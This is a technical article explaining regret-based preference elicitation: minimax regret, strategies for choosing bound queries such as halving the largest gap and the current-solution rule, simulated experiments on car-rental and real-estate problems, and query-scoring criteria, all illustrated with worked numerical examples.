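# Choosing questions and deciding when to stop in regret-based preference elicitation

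## The problem, the regret measure and the questioning loop

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants, well enough to choose on their behalf. Decision analysts do this in interviews, and software does it by asking questions on a screen before it proposes a rental car, a supplier or a medical treatment. The usual way to represent what a person wants is a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. A system that knew the whole function would have an ordinary optimisation problem, which is to find the available option with the highest number.

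Regret-based elicitation is a family of methods for systems that have only partial information about a person's utility function. Such a system calculates how much utility the person could lose in the worst case because of the missing information, chooses questions that could reduce that loss, and stops asking once the loss is small enough. Researchers developed these methods for problems such as product configuration and later applied them to the reward functions of artificial agents.

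### Why systems work with part of a utility function

Specifying a utility function can take millions of numbers. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) modelled the purchase of a house with 20 attributes, including floor area, age, garage and number of bedrooms. Each attribute takes between two and four values, which makes 47,775,744 possible houses, and a utility function without any internal structure would need a number for each. If utility is a sum of terms that each depend on one, two or three attributes, 160 numbers are enough. Some terms need more than one attribute because the attributes matter jointly, as a large yard and a fence do to someone who wants a pool. Asking for 160 numbers still makes for a long interview, and people find such numbers hard to give. In *Preference Programming*,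 a review of methods that tolerate incomplete answers, Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) add that people who have to state their preferences more exactly than they feel confident about may distrust the results.

Most of those numbers would be unnecessary anyway. Preferences among houses that nobody can buy don't affect the purchase, and neither do fine distinctions among houses that are provably worse than another house on offer. Boutilier and colleagues point out that finding a near-optimal choice often takes only a fraction of the information needed to find the optimal one, so the last questions may not be worth the person's effort.

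The methods here need strength of preference, not just a ranking, to determine whether another question is worth asking. When every option has a certain outcome, a complete ranking is enough to make the final choice. But while the ranking is incomplete, the person might prefer some other option to the system's current choice, and the ranking doesn't show whether the difference is trivial or enormous.

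### Measuring what the person could lose

Let $X$ be the set of available options and $\mathcal{U}$ the *candidate set*, which contains all the utility functions still consistent with what the person has said. The candidate set can be a short list, but it is usually continuous, such as all functions whose values lie within certain intervals. Boutilier and colleagues define three quantities that build on one another, in this order.

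The *pairwise regret* of choosing $x$ instead of $x'$ is the most that this choice could cost, over the candidate set:

$$R(x, x'; \mathcal{U}) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; [\,u(x') - u(x)\,]$$

It helps to imagine an adversary who may pick the person's utility function, provided that it fits everything the person has said, and who picks the one that makes $x$ look worst beside $x'$. Let the adversary pick the rival option as well, and the result is the *maximum regret* of $x$, the most that it could fall short of the best available option:

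$$MR(x; \mathcal{U}) = \max_{x' \in X} R(x, x'; \mathcal{U})$$

The system then chooses the option that leaves the adversary the least to work with. The lowest maximum regret that any available option achieves is the *minimax regret*,

$$MMR(\mathcal{U}) = \min_{x \in X} MR(x; \mathcal{U})$$

and the option that achieves it is the *recommendation*. The adversary's best reply to the recommendation is the *witness*: the rival option, together with the utility function that favours it, that gives the recommendation its maximum regret. The rival in the witness is always the best available option under that utility function, since any other rival would produce a smaller loss.

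The same definitions apply when the outcomes of options are uncertain. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* covers decisions such as medical treatments, where the system knows the probability of each outcome but not how the patient values it. In that case, $u(x)$ is expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

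Suppose a system must choose among three options, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 100. The person's answers so far have placed the utility of A between 50 and 60, B between 45 and 80, and C between 0 and 48. Because the intervals are independent, the adversary can set each utility to whichever end of its interval makes regret largest. The pairwise regret of choosing one option over another is then the other option's upper bound minus the chosen option's lower bound.

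| Option chosen | Pairwise regret against A | Against B | Against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A [50, 60] | 0 | 30 | −2 | 30 |
| B [45, 80] | 15 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| C [0, 48] | 60 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

B has the lowest maximum regret, so B is the recommendation and minimax regret is 15. The witness is A, with a utility function that gives A 60 and B 45. The −2 in the first row means that A beats C by at least 2 under every candidate. A therefore dominates C, so C will never be the only best choice, whatever the person's later answers are.

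The subtraction works only while the intervals are independent. Once the person has said that she prefers one option to another, her answer constrains the values jointly, and the adversary can no longer move them separately. When two options share a feature that adds its own term to the utility of each, such as the same garage in two houses, that term cancels from the comparison however uncertain its value is. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem of four yes-or-no features, five feasible combinations and eight uncertain terms. The maximum regrets of the five combinations range from 7 to 18, and the rule selects the one with 7.

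Minimax regret differs from *maximin*, the older worst-case rule that selects the option with the highest guaranteed utility. In the example, maximin selects A, whose utility is at least 50, while B's might be 45. It would still select A if B's interval ran up to 100, because it compares only the lower bounds. Minimax regret compares how much the person could lose by not choosing another option. Choosing A guarantees 5 more points of utility but could leave the person 30 points worse off than choosing B, whereas choosing B could leave them at most 15 points worse off than choosing A. Minimax regret therefore selects B.

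### Asking until the possible loss is small

A minimax regret of 15 may be acceptable or it may not. If it is not, the system can ask something. The general procedure is short:

1. Compute minimax regret over the current candidate set, along with the recommendation and the witness.
2. If minimax regret is within the *tolerance*, a level fixed in advance, stop and propose the recommendation.
3. Otherwise, ask the person a question.
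4. Remove from the candidate set every utility function that the answer contradicts, and return to the first step.

With a tolerance of zero, the system keeps asking questions until it can prove its recommendation optimal, meaning at least as good as every other option under every remaining candidate. A positive tolerance lets it stop earlier, with a known limit on the loss.

Suppose the tolerance in the example is 10 and the system asks whether the utility of A is at least 55. If the person says no, A's interval shrinks to [50, 55], the maximum regret of B drops to 10, and the system stops and recommends B. If the person says yes, A's interval becomes [55, 60]. The maximum regret of A then falls from 30 to 25, but B's stays at 15. Minimax regret therefore also stays at 15, and the system is no nearer to stopping. For this reason, much of the research on these methods concerns the third step,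 and the strategies differ mainly in how they try to avoid questions whose answers leave minimax regret unchanged.

Wang and Boutilier note that an answer may leave minimax regret unchanged but cannot increase it. After an answer, each option's maximum regret is taken over fewer utility functions, so it stays the same or falls. Minimax regret is the smallest of these maximum regrets, so it cannot rise either.

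The argument assumes that the candidate set only shrinks and that the options stay fixed. If the person takes back an earlier answer, utility functions return to the set and minimax regret may rise again. Now suppose a fourth option, D, is added, and its utility is known only to lie between 0 and 100. B could then fall short by 55 and A by 50, so minimax regret rises from 15 to 50 even though the person has not changed their mind.

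The result doesn't extend to the *true regret* either. This is the loss the person would actually suffer under her real utility function, which experimenters can compute in simulations but a system in use cannot. Suppose her real utilities are 52 for A and 58 for B. At the start the system recommends B, and the true regret is zero. It then asks whether B is worth at least 60, and she truthfully says no. B's interval becomes [45, 60], the maximum regret of A drops to 10 while B's remains 15, and the recommendation switches to A. Minimax regret has fallen from 15 to 10, but true regret has risen from 0 to 6. The guarantee improves steadily, but the recommended choice can get worse, although its true regret never exceeds the minimax regret as long as the answers are correct.

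### Where the approach came from

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951 for people who must act without knowing the state of the world. For example, an investor who does not know which way interest rates will move can compare each investment with the best one for each possible movement, then choose the investment whose largest shortfall is smallest. Savage assumed that the payoffs were known and only the state of the world was uncertain. In preference elicitation, the system knows the outcomes of each option, or at least their probabilities, but does not know how much the user will like them. Some psychological theories also use the term "regret", explaining odd choices by the regret people expect to feel, but Boutilier and colleagues use it only as a measure of a system's ignorance about its user.

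The other precursor is work in decision analysis that used partly specified utility functions well before anyone applied regret to them. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a 1986 article, considers a utility function whose weights are constrained only by earlier preference statements. It examines whether the statements are consistent, whether they already imply that one outcome is better than another, and which outcomes could still be best. Work on ISMAUT (imprecisely specified multiattribute utility theory) similarly used constraints on the weights to eliminate dominated options, and the person was asked for more information when several options remained.

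This left a system with no way to choose in the common case where several options survive and the person has had enough of questions. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001), a paper mainly about a graphical notation for utility functions, observes that ISMAUT generally offered neither a way to generate questions automatically nor a way to decide when no action was dominant. In the paper's own method, the person provides the structure of the utility function, and the weights are known only within bounds. A linear program (a standard routine for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints) finds the pairwise regret for every pair of actions, and the action with the lowest maximum regret becomes the provisional choice. The paper also describes the questioning loop in nearly its present form. The system asks the question whose least helpful answer would reduce minimax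 regret the most, adds the answer as a constraint, and repeats until regret is below a threshold or no question is worth the user's effort.

Wang and Boutilier took up the idea in 2003 and wrote that decision analysts appeared never to have applied minimax regret to imprecisely known utility functions. This was not quite right, because *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2001) had already described a method that turns rough judgements about ratios into a partly specified model and then applies decision rules to it. As Salo and Hämäläinen explain in their later review, one of those rules ranks options by "maximum loss of value", which is the same as maximum regret. They recommend it, much as the computer scientists do, because a person who knows how much value she might lose by deciding now can judge whether to go on answering. The two groups seem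 to have reached the same measure within months of each other, but the computer scientists went further in using it to choose the questions.

### The case for a worst-case bound, and the case against

The main alternative is a Bayesian system, which puts a probability distribution over utility functions, recommends the option with the highest average utility, and revises the distribution after each answer. In the example, if every value within an interval is equally likely and the three utilities are independent, the averages are 55 for A, 62.5 for B and 24 for C, so it would also recommend B. But the average loss from choosing B is about 1.5, a tenth of the worst-case loss. A Bayesian system that tolerates an average loss of 10 would therefore recommend B immediately, while a regret loop that tolerates a worst-case loss of 10 would start asking questions.

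Boutilier and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods may be entirely appropriate when a system can put probabilities on utility functions, but they argue that it often cannot. A reasonable starting distribution for a wide class of users is hard to find. Utility functions are also so complicated that calculating with distributions over them requires approximations, which reduce the theoretical advantage of Bayesian methods. Bounds on utilities are easier to obtain, maintain and compute with. This argument is weaker for a system that has already served thousands of similar customers and can estimate a distribution from their choices.

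Boutilier and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on how good the distribution is. An average can never exceed a maximum, so maximum regret also caps the expected loss under any distribution confined to the candidate set. A low expected loss does not cap maximum regret, so a recommendation can be excellent on average and dreadful for the person who receives it. They call the good average "cold comfort" to that person. They mention that procurement clients of automated elicitation tools have objected to merely probabilistic assurances. These clients do not want to miss savings even when the odds of doing so are low, and they want a firm limit on how much further questions could have saved them. This is an anecdote from one industry, but it identifies the kind of user for whom the bound is worth having despite its drawbacks, someone who makes a large decision once and cannot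 average her losses over many repetitions.

Boutilier and colleagues concede that many people consider minimax regret too cautious, on the Bayesian ground that a decision maker might as well judge for herself how likely the various possibilities are. They reply that in their experiments relatively few questions reduced maximum regret to very low levels, often to the point of a provably optimal choice, which left little room for the criterion's pessimism to affect the result. This is a good answer when questions take little effort and the person is patient, but a weaker one when questioning has to end early, because the intervals are still wide. Much simpler rules may then do better on average. Salo and Hämäläinen report simulations in which rules based on central values, such as picking the option whose interval has the highest midpoint, tended to produce a smaller expected loss than other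 rules. They warn that this result depends on assumptions specific to the simulations, such as no correlation among the options, and that the literature offers little guidance on which rule suits which decision.

Boutilier and colleagues also concede that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. When only A, B and C are available, the system recommends B. Adding option D, with an interval from 0 to 100, makes the maximum regrets 50 for A, 55 for B, 100 for C and 80 for D, so the system recommends A instead. This reverses the choice between A and B, even though D ranks third and the person has said nothing new about A or B.

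Adding a dominated option such as C does not have this effect. C is never the only best choice under any candidate, so its presence does not change any other option's maximum regret. The effect comes from options that might turn out best, and these are arguably relevant to a system that does not yet know what the person wants. D could be worth 100 to her, while A has the higher worst-case value. Questioning also limits her loss to at most 10 relative to the best option on the menu if the system continues until minimax regret is within a tolerance of 10, whether or not D has changed the recommendation. Adding D does lengthen the questioning, which now starts from a regret of 50 instead of 15.

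## Choosing a question by the size of the uncertainty

The questioning loop doesn't specify which question the system should ask. A natural choice is to ask about whatever the system knows least precisely. The strategies in this section do this with *bound queries*, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a utility value is at least a stated number. A yes raises the value's lower bound to that number, and a no lowers its upper bound to it. The value may be the utility of a whole option, as in the example with A, B and C, or one term of a larger utility function, such as what a two-car garage adds to a house's utility. In both cases it is a *parameter* of the utility function, and the difference between its two bounds is its *gap*.

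The halve-largest-gap strategy considers every parameter, while the current-solution strategy considers only those that affect the recommendation or the witness. Neither strategy involves predicting how much an answer would reduce minimax regret. Both also have versions for agents that act over many steps, with rewards in place of utilities.

### Halving the largest gap

The halve-largest-gap strategy has three steps:

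1. Find the parameter with the largest gap.
2. Calculate its midpoint, which is half the sum of its two bounds.
3. Ask whether the parameter is at least that number, and move one of the bounds to the midpoint according to the answer.

The gap halves whichever answer the person gives. Boutilier and colleagues print the midpoint as half the difference between the bounds, which must be a misprint for half the sum. B's interval runs from 45 to 80, so its midpoint is 62.5. Half the difference is 17.5, and B is already known to be worth more than that because its lower bound is 45.

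The attraction of halving is that it comes with a limit on the number of questions. The proof starts by showing that gaps cap regret. Each term of the utility function has one parameter for every combination of values that its attributes can take. The *span* of a term is the largest gap among its parameters, and the summed span $m$ adds up the spans of all the terms. Now take the option with the highest upper bound on its utility and call it $x^o$. No rival can be worth more than the upper bound of $x^o$, and $x^o$ cannot be worth less than its own lower bound. Writing $u^{\uparrow}$ and $u^{\downarrow}$ for the two bounds,

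$$MMR(\mathcal{U}) \le MR(x^o; \mathcal{U}) \le u^{\uparrow}(x^o) - u^{\downarrow}(x^o) \le m$$

The last step holds because the distance between the bounds of $x^o$ is the sum of one gap from each term, and no gap exceeds the span of its term. The A/B/C example has a single term with three parameters, so $m$ is C's gap of 48. B has the highest upper bound, and its gap is 35. Minimax regret is only 15, so the cap is loose.

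It remains to show how fast the gaps shrink. Let $g$ be the largest gap and $n$ the number of parameters. As long as some gap exceeds $g/2$, the system asks about a parameter of that kind and brings its gap down to $g/2$ or less. It can do this at most $n$ times before no such parameter is left, so $n$ questions are enough to halve the largest gap, and $kn$ questions are enough to divide it by $2^k$. With a single term, the largest gap is the summed span. Minimax regret is therefore no greater than $\varepsilon$ once $2^k$ reaches $m/\varepsilon$, which takes about

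$$n \log_2 (m/\varepsilon)$$

questions. For the example with a tolerance of 5, this gives $3 \log_2 (48/5)$, or 9.8. The proof counts in whole rounds of three questions, so the guarantee is four rounds, or twelve questions.

Counting the questions for each parameter separately gives a tighter limit. While regret is above 5, the largest gap must also be above 5, so the system never asks about a parameter whose gap is already 5 or less. To reach 5 or less, A's gap of 10 must be halved once, B's gap of 35 three times and C's gap of 48 four times, which makes eight questions at most.

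Boutilier and colleagues state the formula for utility functions with any number of terms, but with several terms it needs a condition. If the gaps are all less than a factor of two apart, each round halves every gap exactly once, so the summed span halves too. If they are further apart, all the questions in a round can be about the parameters with wide gaps. Suppose a product comes in four colours and two sizes, in any combination. Each colour adds between 0 and 100 to its utility, and each size between 0 and 40. With six parameters and a summed span of 140, the formula gives a regret of at most 70 after six questions. If the person answers no every time, all six questions are about colours. Two colours might then still be worth 50 and both sizes might be worth 40, while no colour or size has a guaranteed value above zero, so minimax regret is 90. The guarantee holds if $m$ is instead the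 number of terms times the largest gap, here 200, because that product halves in every round.

The summed span can also be needlessly large, because it may add up gaps that no single option has together. For instance, one term may have its largest gap for houses with a big yard and another for houses with a small one. Boutilier and colleagues note that the cap on regret still holds if $m$ covers only consistent combinations, or only available options, though the system must then solve an optimisation problem to find $m$.

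They also describe a case in which regret can fall no faster than halving the gaps allows. Every attribute contributes its own term, all the gaps are equal, and every combination is available. Suppose a product's only attribute is colour, with five options each worth between 0 and 80, and the person says no to every midpoint question. All the lower bounds stay at zero, so the system does best by choosing the colour with the highest upper bound, which leaves regret equal to the second-highest upper bound. Regret therefore stays at 80 until the system has asked about four colours, then drops to 40. No colour is irrelevant, so the system cannot skip any. If the person keeps saying no, regret keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Query points below the midpoint would reduce regret faster for this person.

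### Asking only about the recommendation and its rival

Most real problems are unlike the five colours, because many parameters have no bearing on the final choice. The current-solution strategy tries to avoid them:

1. Take the recommendation and the rival option in the witness.
2. List the parameters that make up the utilities of these two options.
3. Ask about the one with the largest gap, again at its midpoint.

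An answer reduces the recommendation's pairwise regret against this rival if it raises the recommendation's lower bound or lowers the rival's upper bound. The opposite answer leaves that regret unchanged, but it may still help by lowering another option's maximum regret. In the example, the recommendation is B, the rival is A, and the first question is whether B is worth at least 62.5. If the answer is yes, B is optimal, because A is worth at most 60. If the answer is no, B's maximum regret stays at 15, but A's falls from 30 to 12.5, so A becomes the recommendation.

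The rule as Boutilier and colleagues state it has a small flaw, because the list in the second step includes terms that both options share. A question about one of these terms is wasted, since shared terms cancel when the options are compared. A system can avoid this by leaving them off the list.

Boutilier and colleagues give no limit on the number of questions for this strategy, but it must eventually stop. The recommendation must be at least as good as the rival under at least one remaining candidate. Otherwise the rival would be better under all of them, so its maximum regret would be lower and it would be the recommendation itself. Under the utility function in the witness, the rival is better by the full minimax regret. The difference in utility between the two options therefore varies by at least the minimax regret across the candidate set, and it cannot vary by more than the combined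 gaps of their parameters. So while regret is above the tolerance, at least one of these gaps must be fairly large, and the system halves the largest. After a limited number of halvings, every gap is too small to keep regret above the tolerance. In the worst case, this may take as long as halving the gaps of all the parameters, but the strategy saves questions when many parameters never come up.

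The A/B/C example shows how the current-solution strategy saves questions. Suppose the person's real utilities are 57 for A, 60 for B and 20 for C, and the tolerance is 5. The table lists the questions asked by a system that always halves the largest gap, and the last column marks the ones the current-solution strategy would also ask.

| Question | Answer | New interval | Recommendation | Minimax regret | Current-solution |
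|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is C at least 24? | No | C [0, 24] | B | 15 | Not asked |
| Is B at least 62.5? | No | B [45, 62.5] | A | 12.5 | First question |
| Is C at least 12? | Yes | C [12, 24] | A | 12.5 | Not asked |
| Is B at least 53.75? | Yes | B [53.75, 62.5] | B | 6.25 | Second question |
| Is C at least 18? | Yes | C [18, 24] | B | 6.25 | Not asked |
| Is A at least 55? | Yes | A [55, 60] | B | 6.25 | Third question |
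| Is B at least 58.125? | Yes | B [58.125, 62.5] | B | 1.875 | Fourth question |

Halving takes seven questions, while the current-solution strategy takes four. With the current-solution strategy, regret starts at 15 and is 12.5, 6.25, 6.25 and 1.875 after each successive question. Halving asks the same four questions about A and B in the same order, but also asks three about C. A dominated C from the start, so no answer about C could have changed the result.

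The current-solution strategy also asks a question that doesn't lower regret. Staying with relevant parameters makes a useful answer possible but doesn't guarantee one. When the person says that A is worth at least 55, A's maximum regret falls from 12.5 to 7.5, but B's stays at 6.25 and B is still the recommendation. If the person had said no, B's maximum regret would have dropped to 1.25 and the questioning would have ended.

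Removing dominated options at the start would fix halving in this example, since only A and B would remain. This is easy with three options, but the system cannot check billions of possible products one by one. With that many products, a parameter may also matter only in combinations that nobody would choose or that nobody sells.

### Shortcuts and their weaknesses

The system has to solve a minimax problem before every question to find the recommendation and the witness. This can be slow when there are many options. Boutilier and colleagues tried several rules that require less computation.

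The *optimistic-pessimistic* strategy instead uses the option with the highest upper bound, which is a likely rival, and the option with the highest lower bound, which is a likely safe choice and the one maximin would select. The system can find each with an ordinary optimisation, setting every parameter to its upper bound for the first and to its lower bound for the second. It then asks about the parameter with the largest gap in either option, at the midpoint of that gap.

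In the example, these two options are B and A, so the first two questions are the same as before. After the second answer, B has both the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound. The system therefore skips A and asks whether B is worth at least 58.125. The answer is yes, which reduces regret to 1.875 after only three questions. But choosing questions this way does not produce the minimax regret, so the system still has to calculate it from time to time to know when to stop.

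The *most-uncertain-state* strategy is a version of halving that ignores unavailable options. It finds the available option whose utility has the widest range and asks about that option's parameter with the largest gap. In the example, every option is available and has a single parameter, so this strategy asks the same seven questions as halving, including three about C, which has no chance of being the best option.

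The *second-best* strategy looks the most effective on a small problem. The system asks whether the option with the highest upper bound is worth at least the second-highest upper bound. In the example, it asks whether B is worth at least 60. A yes proves that B is optimal, and a no lowers the highest utility that the adversary can assign to any option. The simulated person says yes, so the system stops after one question.

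With many terms, however, the system cannot ask this question directly, because it can ask only about individual parameters. It has to spread the question over the terms as a series of bound queries. Boutilier and colleagues found that the strategy then made almost no progress, which they attribute to the slow reduction of the leading option's upper bound. In a large catalogue, for example, the car with the second-highest upper bound may differ from the first in one minor feature and have an upper bound almost as high. Each series of queries then tests for only a small reduction in the leading car's upper bound, and after that reduction another nearly identical car takes the lead.

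### Experiments with simulated customers

Boutilier and colleagues tested these strategies on a car-rental problem, a real-estate problem and two groups of randomly generated problems, averaging the results over 45 trials of each. For each trial, they drew a random utility function that fitted the starting bounds and used it to answer every question correctly. In one set of trials, every value within an interval was equally likely, while in another, values near the middle were more likely. The strategies did not use these probabilities, and the results were similar in both sets.

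The small random problems had ten attributes and ten terms, which made it practical to include a method that takes much longer to compute. This method recalculates minimax regret for both answers to every possible midpoint question and asks the one with the largest average reduction. On these problems, the current-solution and optimistic-pessimistic strategies reduced regret almost as fast as this method did.

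The two realistic problems were far larger. *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2005), an earlier conference version of the work, gives their dimensions. Regret in the table is a percentage of the best option's utility.

| | Car rental | Real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 26 | 20 |
| Possible configurations | 61,917,360,000 | 47,775,744 |
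| Terms in the utility function | 36 | 29 |
| Minimax regret at the start | about 18% | 40% |
| Minimax regret later, current-solution strategy | under 2% after 80 questions | under 5% after about 120 questions |
| Time per question, current-solution | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Time per question, current-solution with a time limit | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time per question, optimistic-pessimistic | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

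The car-rental utility function has 150 parameters. Eighty questions can concern at most 80 of them, so regret fell by a factor of nine while the system learned nothing new about at least 70. Under the formula for halving, guaranteeing a ninefold fall in the summed span would take about 475 questions. The saving in questions is harder to judge for real estate, because the conference paper gives 100 parameters and the later article gives 160. If there are 100, the 120 questions amount to more than one per parameter.

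Halving did much worse on car rental. Boutilier and colleagues explain that it asks about parts of the utility function for which no product exists. As evidence, they cite the most-uncertain-state strategy, which avoids that mistake and clearly beat plain halving. It still fell well short of the current-solution strategy. On real estate, both gave what they call reasonable performance. The second-best strategy made almost no progress on either problem.

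The time-limited version stops the minimax calculation after five seconds and uses the best option found so far, which added almost no extra questions. That option's maximum regret is still an upper limit on minimax regret, so the system can safely use it to decide when to stop. Over 80 car-rental questions, a customer would wait nearly two hours in total with the full calculation, under seven minutes with the time-limited version and eight seconds with the optimistic-pessimistic rule. The eight seconds exclude the occasional check of whether to stop. These times come from 3 GHz desktop computers of the period, so the ratios between them are more informative than the times themselves.

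On the larger random problems, with 25 attributes and 20 terms, the optimistic-pessimistic strategy did slightly better than the current-solution strategy, but the difference was not statistically significant. A designer who has to respond quickly therefore has good reason to start with the optimistic-pessimistic strategy.

These experiments are good evidence about which parameters are worth asking about, because every strategy was tested on the same simulated customers. They are weaker evidence about how long an interview with a real customer would last, because the simulated customers never tired or made a mistake, and their true utilities always lay within the starting bounds. Reducing regret to nearly zero in the car-rental problem took about 160 questions. Boutilier and colleagues admit this may be too many for an ordinary consumer purchase, but consider it reasonable for a high-stakes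 configuration.

### Cutting the candidate set through its centre

Bound queries keep the candidate set a box, with one side for each parameter. Other questions can cut it at a slant, leaving a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces and no obvious midpoint. Olivier Toubia and his colleagues in marketing research developed a *polyhedral method* for this case, and Boutilier and colleagues point out that halving the largest gap is a special case of it.

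The polyhedral method replaces the midpoint with the *analytic centre*, and the largest gap with the longest axis of an ellipsoid fitted around that centre. Each face of the polyhedron corresponds to an inequality that every candidate satisfies by some margin. The analytic centre is the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of these margins, which keeps it away from all the faces. In a box, the analytic centre is the midpoint of every interval, and the longest axis runs along the widest interval. For A, B and C, the centre is at 55, 62.5 and 24, and the longest axis runs along C's interval, so the first question is whether C is worth at least 24, as with halving.

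A midpoint question about any of the three options halves the volume of the 10 by 35 by 48 box in the example, so volume alone is not enough to rank the questions. The choice of axis still matters, because cutting across the longest one keeps the set from becoming long and thin, with large disagreements left in one direction.

*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) extends the method to people who follow cumulative prospect theory rather than ordinary expected utility. In this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. The system therefore has to learn a value function for money and two distortion functions, one for gains and one for losses. It then calculates how much capital a financial position needs under the least favourable preferences that still fit the answers.

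Most of their questions offer a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. To design a question about gains, the system first finds the analytic centre of the current polyhedron, then follows the longest axis in both directions to the boundary. The two boundary points are sets of preferences that fit every answer so far but differ widely from each other. The system adjusts the gamble's probability to suit one set and the sure amount to suit the other, while keeping the two options equally attractive at the centre. The answer removes the part of the polyhedron on one side of a plane. Zhang and colleagues prove that this plane passes through the analytic centre under conditions that include certain components of the boundary points being nonzero.

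They tested the method on one simulated decision maker whose true functions they had chosen. After 50 questions of each of three types, plus a short series to compare the scale of gains with that of losses, they generated 100 new choices between a gamble and a sure amount. The elicited functions predicted the simulated preference in 98% of them. This shows the method can recover a complicated set of preferences from error-free answers, but a hit rate doesn't measure regret. It treats a wrong prediction about two nearly equal options the same as one that would leave the person much worse off, and the 2% of wrong predictions could be of either kind.

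Methods that shrink the whole candidate set share halving's weakness. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025), which is about finding the database records a user would like best, criticizes an earlier method for this. That method reconstructs the user's entire utility function, so some of its questions may have nothing to do with identifying the preferred records.

Learning the whole function can still be worthwhile, however, when the system will use it again. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a good approximation of the utility function carries over to a new set of options, whereas a limit on regret generally does not. Suppose that A and B go off the market after the questioning in the example, and the person must choose between C and a new option, E, which is known to be worth 30. The halving system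 has placed C between 18 and 24, so it can recommend E without asking anything more. The current-solution system still has C between 0 and 48, so it would also recommend E, but with a minimax regret of 18, and it would have to ask more questions to reduce that.

The same paper shows that regret itself can measure how well the system knows the whole function, if the set of options is wide enough. Let the person's utility be a list of non-negative weights, scaled to form a vector $u$ of length 1, and let the options be all vectors of the same kind. The best option for a person with weights $u$ is then $u$ itself, with a utility of 1. A system that estimates the weights as $\hat{u}$ and chooses accordingly causes a loss of

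$$1 - u \cdot \hat{u} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert u - \hat{u} \rVert^2$$

If the maximum regret of this choice is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$, every remaining candidate is within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate. Low regret over a short menu does not guarantee this, because comparing its options may never test most of the weights.

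## Choosing a question by the predicted fall in regret

The halving and current-solution strategies always ask at the midpoint of an interval, and neither calculates how an answer would change minimax regret. In 2003, Wang and Boutilier proposed calculating this before asking. Their system compares bound queries by the minimax regret that would remain after a yes and after a no. A bound query can use any number in the interval, so there are infinitely many to compare, but the two regrets depend on that number simply enough that the system can find the best query exactly.

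### Regret after a yes and after a no

At the start of the example, A is worth between 50 and 60, B between 45 and 80, and C between 0 and 48. The system asks whether B is worth at least $l$, the *query point*.

If the person says no, B's upper bound falls to $l$. The maximum regret of A comes from B, so it falls to $l - 50$, or to zero if $l$ is below 50. The maximum regret of B stays at 15, because it depends on B's lower bound. Minimax regret is the smaller of the two:

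$$MMR_{\text{no}}(l) = \min\{15,\ \max(0,\ l - 50)\}$$

If the person says yes, B's lower bound rises to $l$. The maximum regret of B falls to $60 - l$, or to zero if $l$ is above 60, while that of A stays at 30. Hence

$$MMR_{\text{yes}}(l) = \max(0,\ 60 - l)$$

Raising the query point $l$ makes a "yes" more useful and a "no" less useful. Asking whether B is at least $l = 55$ leaves a regret of 5 after either answer, whereas asking about the midpoint, 62.5, can leave a regret of 12.5. With a tolerance of 5, the system can therefore stop after one question if it asks about 55. The simulated person in the earlier comparison had to answer four questions under the current-solution strategy and seven under halving.

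Wang and Boutilier prove that the two functions always have this shape, one rising and one falling, each made of straight segments. They treat options as gambles over outcomes, with a separate interval for the utility of each outcome. The argument for a no has four steps:

1. Suppose the system knew that outcome $i$ was worth exactly $l$. The adversary sets every other utility to whichever bound hurts the chosen option most, and these choices don't depend on $l$. The pairwise regret of $x$ against $x'$ is therefore a straight line in $l$. Its slope is the probability of outcome $i$ under $x'$ minus its probability under $x$.
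2. A no reveals only that the outcome is worth at most $l$. If the line rises, the adversary still picks $l$. If it falls, the adversary does better with the lower bound of the interval, so a flat line replaces the falling one.
3. The maximum regret of $x$ is the highest of these lines over all rivals, so it consists of straight segments and never falls as $l$ increases.
4. Minimax regret is the lowest of these maximum regrets over all options, and it has the same two properties.

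The same argument applies in reverse to a yes. A no rules nothing out at the top of the interval, and a yes rules nothing out at the bottom. Moving up the interval, the regret after a no therefore rises to the current minimax regret while the regret after a yes falls from it, so the two must be equal at some point. That point minimizes the larger of the two regrets. If they are equal along a flat stretch, any point on it will do.

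The system repeats this for each outcome and asks the best question overall. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of outcomes and, at worst, to the square of the number of options. The method is fast for a menu of a few dozen options, but the house-buying problem has more than two quadrillion pairs of houses, so it needs a different way of choosing questions.

### Three ways to score a question

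The person gives only one of the two answers, and the system does not know which it will be. Wang and Boutilier compare three ways of combining the two regrets into a score:

- The *worst-case criterion* assumes the less helpful answer. Its score is $MMR(\mathcal{U}) - \max\{MMR_{\text{yes}}(l),\ MMR_{\text{no}}(l)\}$.
- The *average criterion* gives both answers equal weight. Its score is $MMR(\mathcal{U}) - \tfrac{1}{2}[MMR_{\text{yes}}(l) + MMR_{\text{no}}(l)]$.
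- The *expected criterion* weights each answer by its probability. Its score is $MMR(\mathcal{U}) - [\Pr(\text{yes})\,MMR_{\text{yes}}(l) + \Pr(\text{no})\,MMR_{\text{no}}(l)]$.

*UCP-Networks* proposed the worst-case criterion in 2001. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) explain in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that the criterion also extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

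For the expected criterion, Wang and Boutilier assume that every value in an interval is equally likely. The probability of a yes is then the fraction of the interval above the query point. The table applies this to questions about B and gives the regret that would remain, so lower is better.

| Is B at least... | After a no | After a yes | Worst case | Average | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
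| 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8.57 |
| 55 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
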